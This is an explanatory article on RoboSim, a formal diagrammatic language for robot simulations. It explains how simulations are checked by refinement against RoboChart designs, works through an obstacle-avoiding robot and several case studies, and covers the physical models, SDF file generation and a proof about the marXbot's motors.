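# RoboSim and Ana Cavalcanti's case for verified robot simulation

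## What is RoboSim, and why verify a simulation?

RoboSim is a diagrammatic language for describing robot simulations. Ana Cavalcanti, a professor of computer science at the University of York, developed it with colleagues in York and at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil. It belongs to RoboStar, a framework of languages, tools and verification techniques for robotics. Cavalcanti also directs the research centre of the same name, which has members in the UK, Brazil, Denmark, France, Germany and Norway. Every RoboSim diagram has a mathematical meaning, so an engineer can check whether a simulation is faithful to the design it should represent.

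### Simulations written by hand

A robot simulation is a program that runs a robot's control software against a virtual body in a virtual world. Roboticists use simulations heavily because a virtual robot can crash without hurting anyone. In *Verified Simulation for Robotics*, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and colleagues (2019) describe how they are usually written. An engineer sketches the control software as a state machine, a diagram with boxes for the robot's modes of behaviour (states) and arrows for the changes between them (transitions). The sketch has no exact agreed meaning. A programmer uses it as a guide to write the simulation by hand, often in C or C++, for one simulator. Simulators have different programming interfaces, and some use their own languages, as Cavalcanti also notes in *Modelling and Verification of Robotic Platforms for Simulation using RoboStar Technology*, so code written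 for one rarely works in another.

Developers claim "only a loose connection" between the sketch and the code, as *RoboChart* (Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) puts it, and they adjust the code again, ad hoc, when they move it to a real robot. The simulation code ends up as "the only account of the robotic system", as Cavalcanti wrote in her talk abstract *RoboStar technology*.

Suppose the simulated robot now drives into a wall. The design may be wrong, or the programmer may have made a mistake coding it, and the crash alone doesn't show which. Cavalcanti and colleagues want to rule out the second possibility. If engineers have checked the simulation against the design, the faults it reveals are "design problems, not problems in the coding of the simulation itself", as Cavalcanti, Barnett and colleagues write in *RoboStar technology*, a longer overview of the framework.

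That argument about failures applies equally to successes. If a programmer fills a gap in the design while coding, perhaps without noticing, the simulation behaves well but the design is still wrong. The real software, if someone later builds it from that design, will have the same gap.

A run of a checked simulation is still a test, not a proof. Miyazawa, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) write in *Diagrammatic physical robot models* that "simulations are tests"; engineers who rely on trial and error may find no bad behaviour, but they cannot conclude that it is impossible. Checking the simulation ensures that each run tests the design rather than the programmer's interpretation of it. Cavalcanti does not expect proof to replace testing either, and pointed out in *Designing laboratory robots*, an interview in Scientific Computing World, that robots wear out and people walk in front of them unpredictably.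 The interview also extends the concern about code to the finished robot, because a team that writes separate programs for simulation and deployment has another chance to introduce errors.

*Sound Simulation and Co-simulation for Robotics* (2017), by Cavalcanti, Miyazawa and colleagues, set out an earlier version of the programme, which started from safety. Regulations often kept industrial robots in cages, and autonomous vehicles had no route to certification for civil aviation, so developers stood to gain a lot from good safety evidence. Yet the connections between state machine, simulation and final code were "tenuous". The paper proposed co-simulation, in which several simulators run side by side and exchange data at agreed steps. One component would cover the control software, and others, written in an engineering tool such as Simulink, would cover the physics of the robot and its surroundings.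 The long-term aim was for tools to generate co-simulations automatically, with a guarantee that they preserve the models' properties. The 2019 work on RoboSim concentrates on the control software, but work on co-simulation has continued. *A model-based approach for co-simulation-driven digital twins in robotics* (2026) combines RoboSim with the same industry standard for co-simulation to build digital twins, which are models that support a robot's development and monitoring.

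### Why a design cannot simply run as a simulation

RoboStar's design language, RoboChart, is precise, but a RoboChart design can't simply be run as a simulation to avoid hand-coding. Simulations work in cycles and designs do not, so a simulation has to specify several things that the design leaves open.

Whatever the simulator, one cycle goes like this:

1. The simulation reads the sensor registers. A register is a slot in memory that holds the latest value from a sensor or the next command for an actuator, such as a motor.
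2. It computes a response to those values.
3. It writes the results to the actuator registers.
4. It waits for a fixed number of time units, the cycle period, and starts again.

RoboSim idealises time. Reading, computing and writing take no time and all happen at the same instant, the sample time. The software does nothing between sample times, so if an obstacle appears then, the software does not react until the next reading.

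Control software in RoboChart reacts to an event whenever it occurs, whereas a simulation runs in cycles of fixed length. The design doesn't give the programmer a cycle period or show which actions belong in which cycle. For example, a robot may repeatedly drive until it meets an obstacle and then turn. The time between turns depends on how far away the obstacle is, and there may be no obstacle, so this loop can't be the simulation's cycle. The simulation also has to read the sensor far more often than the robot turns.

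Other questions arise only once there are registers. If the robot senses an obstacle while it is already turning, the RoboChart design ignores the event. In a simulation, the register still holds it, and the programmer must decide whether to clear it. The obstacle may still matter after a quick turn but be out of the way after a slow one. The programmer must also decide what happens when two events occur together and each would trigger a different transition. A design can leave this choice open, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, but simulation programs are normally deterministic, so one event has to take priority. Programmers usually arrange this by handling the less important event only when the other is absent, but standard state machines cannot express "when this event has not occurred".

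RoboSim is a separate language in which these decisions are explicit. Cavalcanti and colleagues set out the contrast with RoboChart roughly as follows.

| | RoboChart (design) | RoboSim (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Interrupts, which get a reaction as they occur | True-or-false values, read once per cycle |
| Control flow | Follows the events | Follows the cycle period |
| Operation calls | Happen at the point of the call | Wait until the simulation writes its outputs |
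| Time | Waits, budgets and deadlines on events, states and operations | A count of cycles, with no wait statement |

A RoboSim model can still leave choices open, and one design may have several correct simulations or none. Engineers can also write a RoboSim model without starting from a RoboChart design.

### The obstacle-avoiding robot in both languages

Cavalcanti and colleagues work through a small example. The robot offers its software two operations: move(lv, av), which sets a forward speed and a turning speed, and stop(). It also provides one event, obstacle, which stands for whatever sensor detects obstacles.

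The RoboChart design has two states, Moving and Turning. On entering Moving, the software calls move(lv, 0), which sends the robot straight ahead, and then executes wait(1), which gives the robot one time unit to respond. Such pauses have to be explicit because the call to move takes no time in this design. The robot continues until an obstacle event occurs. The software then resets a clock called MBC, calls stop() and executes wait([0,1]), which waits either 0 or 1 time units. The design leaves the choice open because a robot may stop almost instantly or may need a moment. The software next enters Turning and calls move(0, av), which rotates the robot. It returns to Moving as soon as the clock reaches PI/av, the angle of the turn divided by the turning speed. The paper uses 45 for PI and 15 for av, which gives 3 time units.

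The RoboSim version keeps the same overall structure but declares a cycle period, here 1, and sorts the robot's services into inputs (obstacle) and outputs (move and stop). A dollar sign marks every use of an input or output, as a reminder that it follows the cycle. So $obstacle is a boolean, true if the register showed an obstacle at the start of the cycle and false otherwise. $move(lv, 0) only records a request to move; the simulation sends the command when it writes its registers.

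The remaining novelty is a marker called exec, which ends the computing part of a cycle. When the state machine can go no further without exec, it stops until the next cycle begins. In the 2019 language no other event can trigger a transition, a rule that Cavalcanti, Sampaio and colleagues also state in *RoboSim Reference Manual*. What was a trigger in the design, such as obstacle, becomes a condition on a transition. (The diagrams in the later overview also use exec as an action on a transition, with the same purpose.)

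To fit the cycle, the simulation splits each of the design's states in two. In SMoving the software records the command to move and passes straight on to DMoving, where it waits for the next cycle. Since a cycle lasts one time unit, this wait replaces wait(1). In the next cycle the software checks $obstacle, and it stays in DMoving if the value is false. If the value is true, the software resets the clock, records stop and then move(0, av), and goes through STurning to DTurning, all within that cycle. It stays in DTurning until a cycle in which the clock has reached PI/av, then returns to SMoving.

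This simulation sets the open wait to 0. Another, equally correct simulation sets it to 1 by adding a state called Waiting between DMoving and STurning. The software can leave Waiting only in the next cycle. In both runs below, the robot meets an obstacle in the second cycle, and the clock limit is 3 units, as above.

| Cycle | $obstacle | Commands if the wait is 0 | Commands if the wait is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
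| 1 | false | move(lv, 0) | move(lv, 0) |
| 2 | true | stop, move(0, av) | stop |
| 3 | false | none | move(0, av) |
| 4 | false | none | none |
| 5 | false | move(lv, 0) | move(lv, 0) |

The clock starts before the optional wait, so the robot turns for three time units in one version and two in the other. Neither version contains a coding error, because the design permits both. If two units are too few to clear the obstacle, the design has a fault that a simulation should reveal. A third correct model keeps both transitions and leaves the choice open, as the design does.

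The version without a pause before turning depends on the wait(1) in Moving. Without that wait, if the robot started right next to an obstacle, the software would have to call move(lv, 0) and move(0, av) in the same cycle, and a simulation cannot call the same operation twice in one cycle. A programmer writing the simulation by hand might well move the later call to the next cycle without further thought. The simulated robot would then avoid the obstacle, but the conflict would remain in the design.

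### Other languages

This comparison of RoboSim with its alternatives comes from Cavalcanti and colleagues, who drew on the literature as of 2019, not on a trial with engineers. The closest relative is Stateflow, a widely used commercial tool for state machines. Stateflow runs the machine once in each cycle for every event that has occurred, whereas RoboSim runs it once per cycle and normally considers all the events together. RoboSim also gives the modeller more freedom over what a cycle contains; for instance, a step need not end on entering a single state. Its language is much more restrictive, but Cavalcanti and colleagues regard this as an advantage because restrictions make verification easier. Among robotics languages, they list RobotML, rFSM and SmartSoft as serving simulation and deployment without a formal semantics. Without that mathematical definition of what a model means, there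 is nothing to prove a simulation correct against. Other tools do support some verification, since Orccad can check timing properties and GenoM can check for deadlock, in which a system gets stuck, but they distinguish RoboSim by its link from a simulation back to a design.

### The mathematics behind the diagrams

That link needs both diagrams in one mathematical language. RoboTool, the framework's editor, produces the translation automatically, so roboticists need not learn the notation. The language is a version of CSP, which describes systems as processes that interact through instantaneous events. RoboChart has an untimed meaning in plain CSP and a timed one in tock-CSP, as *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) explains. In tock-CSP a special event, tock, marks the passing of one unit of time. A wait of n units is then simply n tocks:

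wait(n) = if n == 0 then SKIP else tock → wait(n − 1)

SKIP means "finish", and the arrow means "and then". The part of the design in which the robot drives on until it meets something becomes:

Obstacle = (obstacle → SKIP) □ (tock → Obstacle)

The box means that either an obstacle event occurs and the process finishes, or a unit of time passes and the process starts over. States such as Moving do not appear as events, because an outside observer sees only what the robot senses and does. A simulation can therefore match its design even if its internal structure is quite different.

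"Match" here means refinement. One model refines another if the second allows everything the first can do or refuse to do. Refusals matter because a simulation that did nothing would never do anything forbidden. Cavalcanti and colleagues use a form of refinement that covers deadlocks, livelocks (endless activity with no visible result), and the order and timing of events. A simulation that fixes the optional wait at 0 or 1 can pass this test, but one that waits 2 units before turning fails. The model checker FDR runs the test automatically by exploring the states the two models can reach. If refinement fails, FDR returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the violation.

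FDR cannot compare the robot's two diagrams directly. The design's visible events are obstacles and operation calls, while the simulation's are register reads and writes, so the two would differ from the first event. Cavalcanti and colleagues therefore add the assumptions of a cyclic simulation to the design before comparing the two diagrams.

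## How is a simulation checked against its design?

A design and its simulation differ in timing as well as in visible events. Programmers who write simulations by hand reconcile the two by making assumptions that they seldom write down. Cavalcanti and colleagues expressed those assumptions as three tock-CSP processes that run in parallel with the design. Together, the design and these processes form the specification that a simulation has to meet. The processes follow fixed templates, so a tool can generate them.

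### The three assumptions

The input assumption ties each event that the design can receive to a register reading. The obstacle-avoiding robot has only one input, so its version is short (with simplified names):

Input = read.obstacle?b → if b then ((obstacle → Input) □ Input) else Input

Here ?b is the value in the register, true or false. If it is false, no obstacle event can occur in the design before the next reading. If it is true, the event can occur once, or not at all if the design doesn't use it at that point, for instance because the robot is already turning.

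The output assumption lists, in order, the operations that the design calls during a cycle. At the end of the cycle, it goes through the list in the same order and writes "true" and any parameters to each operation's register. It writes "false" to the registers of all other operations. The order can matter because one operation may change data that a later one uses. If the robot meets an obstacle and turns at once, the calls stop() and move(0, av) become a write of "true" for stop, followed by a write of "true" for move with the values 0 and av. In a cycle without calls, both registers get "false".

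The cycle assumption sets the timetable, where p is the cycle period:

Cycle = read every input; allow design events; write every output once; wait(p); Cycle

This rules out events between sample times. It also prevents the software from calling the same operation twice in a cycle, because each output is written only once.

The specification is then:

Specification = Design ∥ Input ∥ Output ∥ Cycle

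The bars mean that the processes run in parallel. An event that several processes share can happen only when all of those processes are ready for it, so any assumption can block the design. Parallelism alone would let the registers be written before the design has finished responding to its inputs. Cavalcanti and colleagues therefore give the design's own events, whenever it can perform them, priority over register writes and the passage of time, so the specification can't skip an obstacle that the design is ready to handle.

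### Can the design run in cycles?

In their poster *RoboSim*, Cavalcanti, Conserva Filho and colleagues (2022) ask "can a RoboChart model be simulated at all?" This is the question of schedulability, and engineers can answer it before drawing any simulation by using FDR to check whether the specification can deadlock. It deadlocks if the design and the assumptions impose incompatible requirements.

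Cavalcanti and colleagues ran into this themselves, because their first design of the obstacle-avoiding robot lacked the wait(1) on entering Moving. FDR's shortest counterexample has the robot starting next to an obstacle, and everything in it happens at a single sample time:

1. The simulation reads the obstacle register, which holds "true".
2. The design calls move(lv, 0), and the call returns.
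3. The obstacle event occurs.
4. The design calls stop(), and the call returns.
5. The simulation writes move(lv, 0) to its register.
6. The simulation writes stop to its register.

The design must now start the turn by calling move(0, av) before any time passes. But this cycle has already used its one write for move, and the cycle assumption allows only time to pass, so neither can proceed. With wait(1) in place, the design cannot accept an obstacle until one time unit after the first call to move, so the second call falls in a later cycle.

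The cycle period can also cause a deadlock. With the paper's values, the robot turns for 3 time units, after which the design requires an immediate call to move(lv, 0). If the period is 2, the sample times are 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A robot that meets an obstacle at time 2 and starts turning then finishes at time 5, in the middle of a cycle, when the simulation cannot call anything. A period of 1 avoids the problem because every time unit is a sample time. With a period of 3, the robot can meet an obstacle at time 3 and finish turning at time 6, which is also a sample time. The wait(1) in Moving does not cause this problem, since the design then keeps waiting for an obstacle.

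Cavalcanti and colleagues give 1 and 3 as the only valid periods. A period of 3 seems to be valid only if the robot turns without its optional pause. If the robot meets an obstacle at time 3 and pauses for one unit, the design requires a call to move(0, av) at time 4, which is partway through a three-unit cycle.

A period that passes the test may still be a bad choice. The robot travels further between readings when the period is longer, so someone has to argue, separately from the mathematical check, that the sensor's range is long enough.

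The deadlock test takes less work than a full comparison with a simulation, and since no simulation is involved yet, a failure clearly comes from the design or the chosen period. Engineers need to check the design alone first, because if it can already deadlock, the specification will too, whatever the period, and the test is useless.

### Does the simulation follow the design?

The soundness check compares an actual RoboSim model with the specification:

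Specification \ DesignEvents ⊑ Simulation

The backslash hides the design's own events, leaving register reads, register writes and the passing of time. The symbol ⊑ means "is refined by". Both versions of the obstacle-avoiding simulation pass the check, with and without the pause before turning.

To test whether the check would reject bad simulations, Cavalcanti and colleagues planted six mistakes, one at a time, in the version without the pause. FDR rejected all six faulty versions.

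| Change to the correct simulation | Resulting fault |
|---|---|
| No command on entering SMoving | The software does not send the robot forward when it should |
| No exec on the way out of DMoving | The software can call move twice in one cycle |
| No condition on the transition to STurning | The robot can turn when there is no obstacle |
| Conditions on the two transitions swapped | The robot turns when the way is clear and drives on when it is blocked |
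| Extra transition back to DMoving with no condition | The software can ignore an obstacle that the design must handle |
| Obstacle condition tested before exec instead of after | The software acts on the previous cycle's reading |

The last two would be easy to miss in a test run. A simulation with the extra transition may still respond to most obstacles, and one that acts on an old reading is only one cycle behind. These mistakes are good evidence that the definition of soundness is strict enough. But because they were planted in a very small model, they are weak evidence of how many errors engineers would catch in practice.

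### Three case studies

Cavalcanti and colleagues also applied the checks to three larger models. They state in the 2019 reference manual that readers can reproduce the verification of all its examples, which include these three.

In the square example, a robot drives along each side for 5 time units, turns for 2 and stops after four sides. If it detects a collision within the first 3 units of a side, it spends 2 units dealing with it. The simulation, which has a period of 1, passed the soundness check even though it uses only simple states and the design nests some states inside others.

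The team then varied the timings. With 4, 8 and 12 time units in place of 2, 3 and 5, the design can run with a period of 1, 2 or 4. The longest is 4 because that is the greatest common divisor of the three timings. In another variant, the design allowed the collision wait to be anything from 2 to 4 units. A wait of 3 doesn't fit a period of 2, so leaving a choice open in the design can rule out some periods.

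The square design also has a deadline, which requires it to raise its final stop event immediately. RoboSim has no deadlines, so the simulation meets this one by having no exec before the event, which keeps everything in the same cycle. If the design sets a deadline on an input, such as a sensor signal, the control software can't make the signal arrive on time, so engineers have to add an assumption about the robot's surroundings.

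The transporter is one of a swarm of small robots that push a large object towards a goal without communicating. Its design was schedulable, but Cavalcanti and colleagues discovered several modelling mistakes during verification. They found it especially hard to decide where a cycle should end. The software has to read the goal sensor in the current cycle and then again only in new cycles, which "did not seem obvious at first". The corrected simulation passed, and it is deterministic although the design leaves choices open.

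The Alpha algorithm also controls a swarm. Each robot runs two state machines, one for movement and one for communication, and the team could verify them separately. The movement machine makes the robot avoid obstacles and turn at regular intervals. During verification, the team found a schedulability fault in the design, because two conflicting calls to move could fall in the same cycle. They added a wait(1), the same repair they had made for the obstacle-avoiding robot, and then proved the simulation of the movement machine correct.

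The Alpha result is more persuasive than the planted mistakes because the fault was accidental. But the faults in these case studies were in the team's own models, and the team did not compare the method with ordinary testing. The two swarm studies also cover only the software of a single robot, so they prove nothing about whether the transporters together get the object to its goal.

### What a sound simulation can miss

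Soundness is relative to the design. Suppose an engineer enters the wrong turning speed in the RoboChart model, so that the robot turns too fast and hits things. A simulation with the same wrong speed passes the check. If the programmer notices the error and corrects the speed only in the simulation, the check fails. Cavalcanti and colleagues intend this, but it means that calling a simulation "sound" does not imply that the robot behaves well.

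A simulation can also pass the check without doing everything the design allows. If the two-unit turn that follows a pause is too short to clear the obstacle, running only the version without the pause will never reveal the fault. To find it, an engineer has to simulate the version with the pause too, or use a model that leaves the choice open.

The specification's assumptions also exclude any event between sample times, so the comparison does not cover an obstacle that appears and disappears between two readings. The design can respond to such an obstacle, but no sound simulation will show that response. A shorter sampling period reduces this gap but does not eliminate it.

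To find faults in a design, engineers need to check models against requirements. FDR can do this for a RoboSim model even when there is no RoboChart design. In the tutorial *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim*, Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues verify a state machine that decides whether a firefighting drone may continue its mission. One requirement is that the machine must output "false" in the cycle when it receives a low battery reading and in every later cycle. The model passed, on the assumption that every input supplies a value in every cycle. Requirements that involve the robot's body need other kinds of proof, which Miyazawa and colleagues have since worked on.

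### Larger models and other tools

The number of states FDR has to explore can grow very quickly as engineers add variables, clocks and parallel machines. Every constant also needs a definite value. In the drone example, Ribeiro and colleagues had to fix the time limit for a lost radio link and the bit pattern the drone expects to receive. A proof for a turn of 3 time units does not cover a turn of 4, so somebody has to run the check again if the value changes.

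Model checking was feasible for all the 2019 case studies. For larger systems, Cavalcanti and colleagues recommend theorem proving, in which a program such as Isabelle/HOL helps a person construct a general proof. Theorem proving can cover more cases at once but takes more work, and in 2019 they listed automating it as a future task. In *Laws of Timed State Machines* (2023), Cavalcanti, Conserva Filho and colleagues simplified the mathematical meaning of RoboChart, which reduced the number of states and made model checking more efficient.

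Engineers can also translate RoboSim models for a different model checker, UPPAAL, a well-established tool for checking properties that depend on time. *Transforming RoboSim Models into UPPAAL* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes how to turn the models into networks of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Carvalho's project page, *Model transformation from RoboSim to network of timed automata for UPPAAL*, reports that the translation worked on the Alpha algorithm and that one of the next steps was to generate the properties automatically. *RoboSimVer*, by Du, Cavalcanti and Nie, presents a tool that produces both ordinary timed automata and a stochastic version, which adds probabilities.

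Unlike the soundness check, these tools test whether a RoboSim model has a certain property, not whether it refines a RoboChart design. The translation could also introduce an error, and a result from UPPAAL applies to the RoboSim model only if the automata behave as the model does.

### Deriving the simulation automatically

In 2019, Cavalcanti and colleagues proposed a tool that would derive the simulation from the design by steps that are proved correct, so engineers would not need to check each simulation afterwards. The tool would take a schedulable design and a cycle period, keep the design's structure, and fit as much behaviour into each cycle as the assumptions allow. For the obstacle-avoiding robot, it would presumably produce the version without the pause, which is sound but leaves the two-unit turn untested. Engineers could still adapt the result by hand and use the soundness check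 on their changes.

*Laws of Timed State Machines* provides a first stage for this translation. Each law equates two state machines that have the same behaviour, meaning that each refines the other. One law replaces an action inside a state with a call to a new operation that performs that action. Cavalcanti and colleagues prove the laws correct and show that they suffice to rewrite any RoboChart state machine into a normal form, which uses only a few patterns. They also built a tool that does the rewriting. A translator to RoboSim, and a proof that it is correct, would then have to deal only with those patterns.

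The laws, however, turn one RoboChart model into another, and the harder step is translating a RoboChart model into the cycles of a RoboSim model. Slides from Cavalcanti and colleagues show a RoboSim model produced from a verified design by "automatic generation", but the 2023 paper describes the translation as "ongoing work". In the drone tutorial, engineers still develop the RoboSim model themselves.

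## How does RoboSim model the robot's body?

All the checks so far go only as far as the registers. They can show, for example, that the software requests a stop in the same cycle that it reads an obstacle. Miyazawa and colleagues proved this for their version of the obstacle-avoiding software for the marXbot, a small modular robot that moves on tracks and wheels.

A real robot, however, takes time to stop, because its motors have inertia and the current in them takes a moment to change. The software model contains none of these details, so an engineer can't use it to show that the motors stop soon after an obstacle comes near. The engineer couldn't even state this claim in the software's terms, because it is about distances and torques (turning forces), and the software deals only with obstacle, move and stop.

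Miyazawa and colleagues extended RoboSim with two kinds of diagram. The physical model, or p-model, describes the robot's body, and the platform mapping connects the body to the software. The software model, or d-model, lists the services it needs without specifying a robot, so engineers can pair the same software with different bodies.

### Links, joints, sensors and actuators

A physical model consists of nested blocks. The basic block is the link, a rigid piece of the robot. Blocks inside the link, called bodies, give its shape and properties such as friction. A joint belongs to one link and lets another link move relative to the first. Links can also be attached to each other by a fixed connection. Sensors and actuators sit inside links or joints.

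The marXbot's base has a central link, Core, with a "treel" (a unit that combines a track with wheels) on each side. The model defines the treel once and uses it twice, turning one copy around so that both driven wheels face outwards. Core also contains two hinges, each with a motor that drives one wheel. Twenty-four infrared proximity sensors surround Core, and the diagram shows them as a single block with an index from 0 to 23. Every block's position is relative to the block that contains it, so moving a treel also moves everything in it.

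Existing robot description formats cover much of this. What they lack is equations for how the devices behave, which Cavalcanti describes as the "most distinctive feature" of RoboSim's block diagrams. The marXbot base needs three kinds of device:

- The infrared sensor has one equation, which turns the distance to an obstacle into a voltage. Engineers can obtain it by fitting a curve to measurements from the real sensor.
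- The motor takes a desired turning speed and produces a torque. Its built-in controller compares the desired speed with the actual one and sets a voltage, which drives a current, which produces the torque. The equations include the motor's inductance, which prevents the current from changing instantly, and the voltage that a spinning motor generates against its supply.
- The hinge takes the motor's torque and the motion of Core, and its equations give the resulting forces, velocity and acceleration of the wheel.

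Engineers can change these definitions or write new ones. The library's hinge has no friction, for instance, but Miyazawa and colleagues show how to subtract a friction torque from its total:

friction torque = mu × F × r × sgn(v) + b × v

Here mu is the friction coefficient, F the force along the joint's axis, r the joint's radius, v its speed and b a damping constant. The function sgn(v) gives the sign of the speed, so friction always opposes the motion.

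RoboTool checks physical models against 39 rules specific to RoboSim. One requires every joint in a complete robot to connect two links. The rules do not check whether parts overlap in space, a check Miyazawa and colleagues leave to simulators.

### From a sensor voltage to a motor speed

The platform mapping defines each of the software's inputs and outputs in terms of sensors and actuators. RoboTool rejects a mapping that leaves out an event or operation. The marXbot's mapping has three entries.

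| Software model | Platform mapping | Physical model |
|---|---|---|
| obstacle | True if the voltage of proximity sensor 1 is at least 3.0 | The sensor turns distance into voltage |
| stop() | Sets the desired speed of both motors to 0 | The motors turn desired speeds into torques |
| move(lv, av) | Calculates a desired speed for each motor from lv and av | The motors turn desired speeds into torques |

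The entry for move consists of four equations. The usual calculation for a robot with two driven wheels is:

left wheel = (lv − av × d/2) / r

right wheel = (lv + av × d/2) / r

where d is the distance between the wheels and r is their radius. In the marXbot model the wheels are 6 cm to either side of the centre and have a radius of about 2.5 cm. A call to move(0.1, 0), which requests 10 cm per second straight ahead, would therefore set both wheels to 4 radians per second. A call to move(0, 1), which requests a turn on the spot at 1 radian per second, would set them to 2.4 radians per second in opposite directions.

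The mapping also reveals a problem that the soundness check cannot detect. Since stop() and move() set the same two motor inputs, a program that calls both in one cycle gives the motors conflicting commands. Miyazawa and colleagues advise against this. The 2019 simulation without a pause before turning does it, yet is still sound. The marXbot software has the pause, so the motors receive the stop command one cycle before the command to turn.

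### An SDF file for the simulator

RoboTool can turn a physical model into an SDF file, which simulators such as Gazebo and CoppeliaSim can load. Engineers can simulate the whole robot by combining this file with code that RoboTool generates from the software model. If the physical model leaves a constant unspecified, such as the length of a part, RoboTool prompts the engineer for a value, so one model can produce many variants of a robot.

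The translation to SDF follows 42 rules. RoboTool writes out each of the 24 proximity sensors separately, copies the contents of both treels, and calculates where everything is. SDF cannot connect links directly, so RoboTool turns each fixed connection into a joint that cannot move. The file for the marXbot's base alone has 1,322 lines.

SDF has no general way to express equations, so RoboTool leaves them out. Engineers instead attach annotations that identify the kind of device the simulator should use. For example, a distance sensor's equation might suit a sonar, a lidar or a camera, and the annotation specifies which. SDF also has no general tag for actuators. Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues note in *RoboTool Developer's Manual* that CoppeliaSim does not implement the actuators in the generated files, although they are useful in Gazebo.

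Miyazawa and colleagues tested the translation on more than 120 small models, each focused on one construct of the notation, and on six larger case studies of real robots: a drone, two arms and three ground robots. They loaded the resulting files into CoppeliaSim and inspected them. This is good evidence that the translator handles the whole notation, but weaker evidence that the simulated robots move correctly, since many of the small models cannot be simulated meaningfully.

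The paper includes a table with the following figures for four of the larger models.

| Robot | Blocks in the diagram | Lines of SDF | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting drone | 39 | 1,952 | 57 ms |
| marXbot (complete) | 49 | 2,471 | 73 ms |
| Dressing arm | 54 | 838 | 41 ms |
| Manufacturing arm | 21 | 428 | 40 ms |

The paper's text gives different block counts for three of them: 43 for the drone, 50 for the dressing arm and 22 for the manufacturing arm. It does not explain the differences, but they are small, and with either set of counts, a few dozen blocks can replace hundreds or thousands of lines.

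### What the larger models revealed

The firefighting drone's physical model combines a commercial drone, the M600, with a payload that the team's collaborators built. The mapping connects the software to devices such as the battery monitor, which supplies the battery percentage. Fast generation helped the modellers correct mistakes in the model. They could load the drone into Gazebo, look at it, correct the diagram and generate a new file within a couple of minutes. In one early version they saw that two rotor arms were in the same place. They also found misplaced links in the gimbal (a pivoting mount) and parts with inaccurate masses.

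Nobody had planted these mistakes, so they are better evidence of practical value than deliberate errors would be. But a person had to look at a picture to find the overlapping arms, and Miyazawa and colleagues acknowledge that some mistakes may become apparent only when the model moves. They also found that getting coordinates right still took significant effort.

The dressing arm helps a person with limited mobility put on a coat. The model represents a commercial Franka-Emika arm as nine links and eight motorised joints, with force sensors throughout and a custom gripper at the end. The modellers could adapt it quickly to arms from other manufacturers. They mainly complained that they had to give each link an absolute position, when positions relative to the joints might have been more natural.

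The manufacturing arm uses a camera to identify parts on a conveyor belt, then picks them up and assembles devices. The arm is the most complete use of RoboSim for simulation among the cases the paper describes in detail. The team had a RoboChart design, a RoboSim software model that refines it, and a physical model. They generated a simulation from the software and physical models and used it to run test scenarios in CoppeliaSim. RoboStar published the physical model and its SDF file in *Assembly Line Arm*.

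RoboSim's physical models cover only rigid bodies. They cannot represent a soft gripper that deforms as it closes, or the stress in a bending arm. The coat is soft too, so a proof about the dressing arm's model could not show how the fabric pulls on the person wearing it. Miyazawa and colleagues plan to relax this restriction.

The RoboSim team did not run a full usability study with practitioners. Three of the six larger models came from people who had not developed the notation, which suggests that others can learn it. It is not yet known whether a typical roboticist would work faster with RoboSim than with CoppeliaSim's own 3D editor, which shows each change immediately. The team preferred RoboSim for the manufacturing arm because entering exact positions was easier.

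### Software steps and continuous motion

To prove properties of the robot, engineers need the equations that the SDF file leaves out. RoboTool puts them in a second output, a mathematical model written in CyPhyCircus. This language extends CSP with variables that change continuously, such as a distance or a torque. Tock-CSP, the language used for software models, cannot describe such changes because its time advances in whole units.

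The full model has two processes that run in parallel, one for the software and one for the body. They share the register reads, the register writes and the tock events. After setting its initial values, the body process repeats these steps:

1. It evaluates the sensor conditions in the platform mapping and sends the results to the software. For the marXbot, it sends "true" for obstacle if the voltage is at least 3.0.
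2. It receives the software's commands and sets the motor inputs accordingly.
3. It counts the tocks that end the software's cycle. No physical time passes during these first three steps.
4. It resets a timer and lets all the quantities in the equations change continuously until the timer reaches the length of one cycle.

That length is the cycle period multiplied by the duration of a time unit:

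physical time per cycle = cycle period × tscale

If the period is 5 units and each unit lasts 0.5 ms, the robot moves for 2.5 ms between readings. The diagrams don't specify a value for tscale, so engineers can leave it open or choose one when they generate the model.

The combined model hides the register events. An observer sees only what goes into the sensors and what comes out of the actuators and joints, so engineers have to state properties of the robot in those terms. For example, they have to express "the software calls stop" as a statement about the torque of two motors.

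### A proof about the marXbot's motors

Miyazawa and colleagues used this model to prove a version of the claim about the motors. The proof has two preconditions. At the start, the obstacle must be further away than sensorThreshold, the distance at which the robot can sense it, and the robot's set speed must be below a maximum. The robot may already be moving. The property itself is:

Whenever the distance at a sample time is at most sensorThreshold, there is a moment, at that sample time or less than t after it, when both motor torques are 0 to within 10⁻⁹.

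(The formula refers to proximity sensor 0, whereas the mapping uses sensor 1. This may only be a difference in numbering.)

The team encoded the CyPhyCircus model and stated the property in Isabelle/UTP, a theorem prover built on Isabelle. To automate the proof, they combined Isabelle/UTP with Flow*, a model checker for hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuous change. The paper's introduction pairs Flow* with FDR instead, but its account of this proof names Isabelle/UTP.

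Miyazawa and colleagues explain in the developer's manual that Isabelle/UTP can reason about a model whose constants have no values. Hybrid model checkers such as Flow* need those values, as does FDR, so a proof that relies on Flow* presumably applies only to the motor and sensor values that the team chose.

The result shows that engineers can prove a property that spans the software, the sensor and the motors. But it is a weaker statement about safety than it first appears. The paper gives no figure for t, which it describes as the variable for the current time, so "soon" has no numerical limit in the formula. The clock also starts at a sample time, so t leaves out any wait for the next reading.

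More importantly, the formula requires zero torque only at a single moment. It could hardly require it for longer, because this software starts a turn one cycle after a stop. But torque can be zero while the robot is still moving. For example, it passes through zero when a motor switches from driving a wheel to braking it. To show that the robot avoids a collision, engineers would need to prove something about its speed and how far it travels. The hinge's outputs include the wheel's velocity, so the model contains at least some of what such a proof would need.

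The marXbot is the only case study in the paper with a proof of this kind. Miyazawa and colleagues write that proof automation needs further work and call it the main direction for their research.

### The simulator has its own physics

A proof about the CyPhyCircus model does not verify what happens in the simulator. When CoppeliaSim or Gazebo loads the SDF file, a physics engine calculates the robot's motion and collisions. It uses its own equations, often fast approximations, and different engines make different assumptions. Miyazawa and colleagues state that agreement with the model's equations "is not guaranteed". For example, if the simulated motor responds faster than the modelled one, the simulated robot may stop in time when the modelled robot would not.

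This weakens the original argument for checked simulations, which was that a failure would point to the design. If the marXbot hits a wall in a simulation with sound software, the design may be wrong, or the engine may have simulated the motors or sensors differently from the model.

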